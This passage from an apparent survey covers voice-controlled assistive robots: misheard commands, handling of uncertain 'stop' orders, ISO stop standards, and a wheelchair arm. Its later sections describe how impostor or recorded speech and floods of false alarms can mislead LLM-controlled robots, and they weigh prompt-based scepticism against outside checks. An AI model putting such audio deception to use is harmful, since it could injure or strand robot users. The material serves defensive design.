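|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides alone | 41.2 | 88.4 | 3.1 |
| Threshold on content confidence only | 36.5 | 79.0 | 6.8 |
| Model with the best prompt | 19.4 | 84.7 | 23.5 |
| Fuzzy rules, addressedness judged from the transcript | 21.6 | 83.0 | 24.9 |
| Fuzzy rules, addressedness judged from the audio | 7.9 | 84.6 | 65.8 |

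Other versions of the layer that judged from the audio whether someone was talking to the model gave similar results. They executed 7 to 10% of side talk and served about 83 to 85% of valid requests. The last two rows are the most direct evidence that hearing the audio helps, because they use the same model and rules, and the model makes this judgement much better from the audio than from the transcript. The benefit depends on using the judgement in a separate decision, since the model that decided alone also had the audio, without the same benefit.

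The figures for valid requests are calculated as if every question succeeds. If only 80% do, the fuzzy rules serve 79.0% of valid requests, fewer than the prompted model, which never asks. Ivry and colleagues warn that asking doesn't guarantee recovery, because the user may refuse to continue or the agent may not use the answer correctly. Under their proposed scoring, an agent fails if it places a wrong order and later cancels it, or if it guesses a missing number correctly without asking. A wheelchair that starts down the wrong ramp and turns back would also fail.

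The versions of the layer also asked a question in more than a third of the side-talk recordings. Latif and colleagues count these as interruptions, not as wrong actions. But if one in ten of the people asked absent-mindedly said "yes", the share of side talk executed would rise from about 8% to between 11 and 12%. Designers can make the layer ask less often, but it then executes more side talk. When it asked in 15% of all recordings instead of 33%, it executed 13.2% of the side talk.

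The researchers tested each input's contribution by replacing that input with a constant and retuning the rules. Without addressedness, the layer executed 33.8% of the side talk. Without the action-risk input, it carried out five times as many high-risk requests with wrong content, mostly misheard numbers and names. Without speaker match, correct silence in the bystander test fell from 65.8% to 52.1%. Removing content confidence mainly reduced the number of valid requests served, because the agent no longer questioned misheard commands. Content confidence was Whisper's average word-fragment probability, which Huo and colleagues found unreliable in heavy noise. A better score for the words that determine the action might have contributed more.

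Training the model to ignore bystanders could make the separate layer unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues' trained model ignored 91% of bystander commands, compared with 66% for the layer. Latif and colleagues reply that such a model still doesn't weigh the risk of an action or choose to ask, and that designers would have to retrain it for new conditions. They suggest using the model's judgement as the layer's addressedness input. A small separate detector also worked well. It took 9 milliseconds, and with signals from several microphones it cut executed side talk to 4.1%. A robot could plausibly use the same method, but none of these experiments involved one.

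### A wheelchair arm with five checks

In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) put an audio-language model and a separate set of checks on a real robot, a low-cost arm mounted on a wheelchair. Users normally steer such arms with a joystick, one direction at a time, but with this system they can say "bring the cup up so I can drink".

A laptop on the wheelchair listens for the wake phrase "Hey Rudi" and sends audio to the cloud only after hearing it. A second detector on the laptop listens constantly for "stop" and "pause". It signals the arm's controller directly, because a stop command has to work even if the network or the language model fails.

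After the wake phrase, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite receives the raw audio and fills in a structured request with six fields. For the drink, it enters the cup as the target and the user's mouth as the destination. It also names the movement program, lists the checks the request must pass and records a transcript for later inspection. If the user says only "bring that", the system asks which object they mean. A remark to a caregiver should produce no request.

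Ordinary software then checks the request in this order:

1. The function and the fields follow the required format.
2. The target and destination are present and unambiguous.
3. The arm has a trained program for this task, and the task is authorised.
4. The controller is ready, the camera can see the target, and nobody has interrupted.
5. The size of each step, the speed and the reach stay within set limits.

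If the target or destination is missing or ambiguous, the system asks the user about it. If any other check fails, it rejects the request and the arm doesn't move. An accepted request starts SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. Xiao and Cossovich trained it separately for each pair of target and destination, using 50 demonstrations per pair. The model receives a fixed written instruction from its training, never the user's own words, so odd phrasing can't produce an unusual movement. However, the arm can do only the tasks its designers prepared.

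| | Trials | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Handling a spoken command | 60 | 55 |
| Delivering an object | 20 | 16 |
| Stopping on command | 20 | 20 |

Xiao and Cossovich chose raw audio to avoid transcription errors on short commands, but they didn't compare it with a recogniser. The 60 commands, all spoken by the first author, were ten phrasings of each of four supported requests and 20 utterances that were ambiguous or meant for someone else. With so few trials, the true success rate for that one speaker could plausibly lie anywhere between 82 and 97%. The paper doesn't break down the five failures, so it's unclear whether any of them would have moved the arm. Most failed deliveries were missed grasps. The arm stopped moving a median of 210 milliseconds after the end of the word "stop".

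The checks apply rules to the request but don't estimate the probability that the model misheard. Suppose a cup and a can stand on the tray, and the arm has a program for bringing each to the user's mouth. The user asks for the can, but the model enters "cup". The format is correct, the target is unambiguous and visible, the program exists, and the movement stays within its limits, so the arm brings the cup. The recorded transcript may well contain the same mistake, because it comes from the same model. If the cup weren't on the tray, the fourth check would stop the arm, but only by chance.

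The structured request would be a convenient place to add such a probability. For example, a small recogniser on the laptop could process the same audio, and the system could ask the user whenever the recogniser and the model disagreed about the target. The threshold for asking would have to suit the people who use the arm, whose speech may be much harder to recognise than the first author's. Wheelchair users haven't tried the system yet, and a study with them is under ethics review.

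## What should a robot do with an uncertain "stop", or with speech meant to deceive it?

When a robot isn't sure it heard "stop", the cautious choice is usually to obey, whereas with a command like "go down the ramp" it is usually to ask. Asking about "stop" can be dangerous because the robot keeps moving until it gets an answer.

Suppose the wheelchair is heading for the steep ramp and hears something that might be "stop". Let p be the probability that the user said it. Ignoring a real "stop" loses 500 points. A needless halt loses 10, because the wheelchair then has to ask whether to continue. Asking while it drives also loses 10, and there is, say, a 50% chance that it reaches the ramp before the user can answer. The expected losses are:

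- keep driving: 500p
- halt, then ask: 10(1 − p)
- ask while driving: 10 + 250p

Halting loses less than asking while driving for every p above zero. It also loses less than driving on when

10(1 − p) < 500p, so p > 10/510, or about 0.02

At p = 0.1, driving on loses 50 points on average, asking loses 35 and halting loses 9. The threshold for starting down the same ramp was 0.983.

A threshold of 0.02 means that the wheelchair should accept up to 50 needless halts for every real "stop". Suppose its microphone picks up 1,000 other remarks for each real "stop", and its detector catches 99% of the real ones but also reacts to 1% of the other remarks. That causes about ten needless halts for each real "stop", which is within that limit. But a user who has to restart the wheelchair ten times may switch the detector off.

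Once the wheelchair has halted, the usual rule applies again, and "go on" requires as much confidence as any other order to move.

### When halting is dangerous

The rules for emergency stop buttons rest on similar reasoning. ISO 13850, the international standard *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires designers to build the emergency stop so that people can decide to use it without considering its effects. The designer has to consider those effects in advance, because the machine must halt "without creating additional hazards".

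An uncertain "stop" is difficult to handle when a robot is holding a pan of hot oil or helping someone stand up. If its arm simply goes limp, it may drop the pan or let the person fall. If a needless halt now loses 300 points, the threshold for stopping rises to 300/800, or 0.375, and the robot will ignore many real commands.

It is better to change how the robot stops. It can hold its position and keep its grip, then ask whether to lower the load. A needless halt then does little harm, so the threshold for stopping can stay low. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of ISO 13850, describes a "category 1" stop, in which the machine brakes under power and cuts the power only after it has stopped. ISO 13850 notes that magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place, may have to keep running even after that.

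Staying still is sometimes dangerous. If a robot arm has trapped someone's hand against a table, it needs to back away. ISO 13850 doesn't allow the emergency stop to interfere with releasing trapped people, and it lets designers include a reverse movement. If a wheelchair is halfway across a road, neither driving on nor stopping is clearly safe, and the robot can't tell from the word "stop" alone what the user has seen.

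### Keeping "stop" away from the planner

A robot needs very little language understanding to obey "stop", so designers can handle the command separately. In *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands*, Telkes, Angleraud and Pieters (2023) used a small fixed vocabulary to control a robot arm. Their system queues ordinary commands, but a stop command bypasses the queue.

One non-native English speaker said each command ten times in quiet and ten times in noise like that of a busy restaurant. The speech system recognised "stop robot" and "stop execution" every time, but in noise it recognised "open tool" and "close tool" only seven times out of ten. Because the two stop phrases were tried only 20 times in noise, the true miss rate for this speaker could plausibly be as high as 14%. The test didn't include "stop" on its own, which a frightened person is more likely to shout.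 It also counted missed commands but not false alarms.

The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* acts on an ordinary command only if it ends with "execute", but "STOP" takes effect on its own and bypasses the planner. This makes sense because the extra word guards against unwanted movements without delaying a halt. In the recognition test, three participants each said "Stop" once and the system recognised all three, but a system that missed half of all stop commands would have a one in eight chance of the same result.

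The arm took 1.41 seconds on average to stop. The command bypasses the planner, but an outside service still transcribes the audio, which may explain part of the delay. An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second could travel about 35 centimetres in that time. At the same speed, VoiceGuard's arm, whose stop detector runs on the wheelchair's own laptop, would travel about 5 centimetres in its 210 milliseconds.

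The 2025 arm starts moving again when the user says "OKAY". People often say this word to someone else, so it's a poor choice for restarting the arm. A rarer phrase or a button would be safer.

Keyword detectors also miss urgent speech that doesn't contain the keyword, such as "no, no, the other way!" A language model may understand this, though more slowly. The designer can run both and let either halt the robot, but not cancel the other's halt. If the detector misses 5% of urgent calls, the language model misses 20%, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. The robot will also halt needlessly more often, but this usually does little harm.

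### Can speech serve as an emergency stop?

Speech alone doesn't appear to qualify as an emergency stop device under ISO 13850, which defines the device as a "manually actuated control device". Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* lists buttons, pull ropes, pedals and rods.

The standard's other requirements are also hard to meet with speech. The emergency stop must be available at all times and override every other function, but a microphone can miss a command in a loud room, and some users can't shout. After a halt, the stop must stay in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. The 2025 arm's "OKAY" command seems to reset the stop and start the arm at the same time.

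The current standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which came out in a new edition in 2025. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers three kinds of stop and makes ISO 13850 part of its requirements. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of a robot safety committee, explains what they are for:

| Stop | Purpose | Default reliability level |
|---|---|---|
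| Emergency stop | end all hazardous functions of the machine | c |
| Protective stop | end the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | d |
| Normal stop | halt safely in everyday use, for example without dropping a load | not listed in the article |

The levels run from a to e, with e the strictest. The emergency stop can have a lower level than the protective stop because it is a backup, and ISO 13850 doesn't let designers use an emergency stop in place of other safeguards. Designers can depart from the default levels if they do a more thorough risk assessment. Even so, a speech recogniser on an ordinary computer would probably struggle to reach either level. A designer can still add a spoken "stop" as an extra way to halt the robot if a physical device is also within reach.

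ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), or ISO 13482, covers personal-care robots and is the relevant standard for robots in homes. It refers designers to ISO 13850 and defines a protective stop as one that allows "an orderly cessation of motion". It also requires them to consider how uncertain the robot's decisions are and what hazards wrong ones could cause. Acting on a misheard order would fall under this requirement, even if the robot's hearing worked as designed.

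A revised edition of ISO 13482, ISO's *Robotics*, reached the final approval phase in 2026. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), keeps the reference to ISO 13850 and has separate headings for the hazards of shutting down a wearable robot and of becoming unstable while carrying a load. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people. ISO 10218-1 doesn't cover carrying people either, and the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 excludes medical devices. None of these three documents therefore covers a robotic wheelchair sold as a medical device, so its designer has to use other standards.

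### When the words are clear but the command is false

A speech recogniser's confidence score measures how well a sound matches certain words, not who made the sound or why. A clear recording of the user saying "go down the ramp" could score 0.99, and the score would be accurate because the recording contains those words. An impostor who speaks clearly can also get a high score.

If there is only a 50% chance that the order comes from the user, even a perfect recogniser can't raise the chance that the user wants the trip above 50%, which is far too low for the ramp.

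Calibration can't protect a robot from deceptive speech, because designers calibrate confidence scores on ordinary speech, and a deceiver can choose sounds that score well. KnowNo has the same limit, because its guarantee holds only if new commands come from the same distribution as the examples used to calibrate it.

Researchers have shown that hidden or false audio can mislead voice systems. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on deceiving speech recognisers and speaker verification software, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person.

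A robot that acts on a false order to move can injure someone directly. A false "stop" usually wastes time, but repeated false stops can leave a wheelchair user stranded. The designer could tell the language model to be sceptical of what it hears, but then it may also ignore people who are right.

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) measured this trade-off in a simulated home robot. They tested four models that take in images and text, with different instructions about how far to trust the audio. Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable reduced halts in response to the most disruptive false alarms from 68% to 12% on average. But with those instructions, every model responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards.

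The wheelchair's numbers allow a rough estimate of what this trade is worth, if we assume that without the sceptical instructions the models would have heeded genuine alarms 68% of the time, the same rate as for false ones. The study did not establish that rate for genuine alarms. For each false alarm, the instructions save about 0.56 × 10 = 5.6 points. For each genuine alarm, they lose at least 0.61 × 500, or about 305 points. They would be worthwhile only if false alarms outnumbered genuine ones by more than about 54 to 1. Someone trying to disable the robot might produce that many, but the instructions would then make it ignore almost all genuine alarms.

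The study tested only the models' decisions, without a physical robot, and only defences that a designer can write into a prompt. Steinberg and Gal recommend checks outside the language model instead, but didn't test them.

### Checking the speaker and the scene

Speaker verification is one such check, and it has to work on the audio rather than the transcript. It makes a visitor less likely to send the wheelchair somewhere by accident, but it protects less well against deliberate deception, since a recording of the user contains the user's own voice. It can also reject the real user, for example when illness changes their speech.

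Verifying who is speaking may do more harm than good for "stop", because a visitor who sees a child on the ramp has to be able to halt the wheelchair. Suppose one real "stop" in four comes from a voice the robot doesn't know. A robot that ignores unknown voices then loses an average of 125 points per real "stop". If there are ten needless halts for each real one, verification saves at most 100 points, even if it prevents them all. A sensible arrangement is to let anyone stop the robot but accept risky movement orders only from authorised people.

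A robot can also compare what it hears with what its cameras show. If someone shouts that a child is in the way, a clear view of an empty path is evidence that the warning is false. But the child may be behind the robot, and some hazards have no visible sign. If the robot waits for its cameras to confirm every warning, it will ignore warnings about hazards it can't see, which are the ones it needs most. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, instructions to check warnings against the image reduced halts from false alarms in three models and increased them in the fourth.

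The robot should be able to treat what its camera shows as an added reason to halt, but not as a reason to ignore a person who says "stop". If the audio and the image disagree about a movement order, the robot has good reason to ask. For example, if the user says "bring me the soup" but the robot sees nobody in the room, it can wait.

### A separate channel for the operator

The robot can also take important orders through something other than the microphone, such as a button, a paired phone or a touch screen. It can then use background speech to inform its decisions without treating it as an order. In Steinberg and Gal's simulation, all four models halted less often for false alarms when the operator's instructions arrived as text, separate from the audio.

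This gives up much of the convenience of voice control, and some people use voice because they can't easily use their hands. But they may not need a separate channel for every order. The wheelchair could accept speech for ordinary trips and require one press of an adapted switch before it goes down a ramp. A spoken confirmation would protect less, because whoever faked the order could also fake the "yes".

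The press still depends on the user's attention, because people may approve a false request out of habit. The channel must also be secure, since a stolen phone could be as useful to an impostor as a recording.

### Limits that hold whatever the robot heard

The most dependable protection is a controller that enforces limits on speed and force that no spoken command can change, because the robot then doesn't have to decide whether a command is genuine. ISO 13482 defines such limits as the highest speed or force that doesn't create an unacceptable risk. For industrial robots, IBF Solutions describes a mandatory function that reduces speed to at most 250 millimetres per second, along with limits on force and pressure for robots that may touch people. Its article distinguishes clamping a hand from pushing an arm away, because a person who is clamped can't move out of the way.

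Suppose the wheelchair normally drives at one metre per second and slows to a quarter of that near the ramp. Its kinetic energy falls to a sixteenth, because it grows with the square of the speed. The wheelchair also takes four seconds to cover the last metre instead of one. Even with the 2025 arm's average delay of 1.41 seconds, a "stop" spoken at the start of that metre could take effect in time.

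In the formula for acting or asking, such limits reduce C, which measures how bad a wrong action would be. Better recognition raises p, but a deceiver can make p misleading. Even then, the limits keep C lower, as long as they are in a part of the controller that the language model can't change. They also protect people when the robot has misheard.

Speed and force limits don't protect against every harmful order. A wheelchair can tip over at the edge of a staircase even when moving slowly, so it also needs sensors that detect the drop and a rule against driving over it. A robot arm can pour bleach into soup without exceeding any force limit, so it must also check what it is pouring and where.
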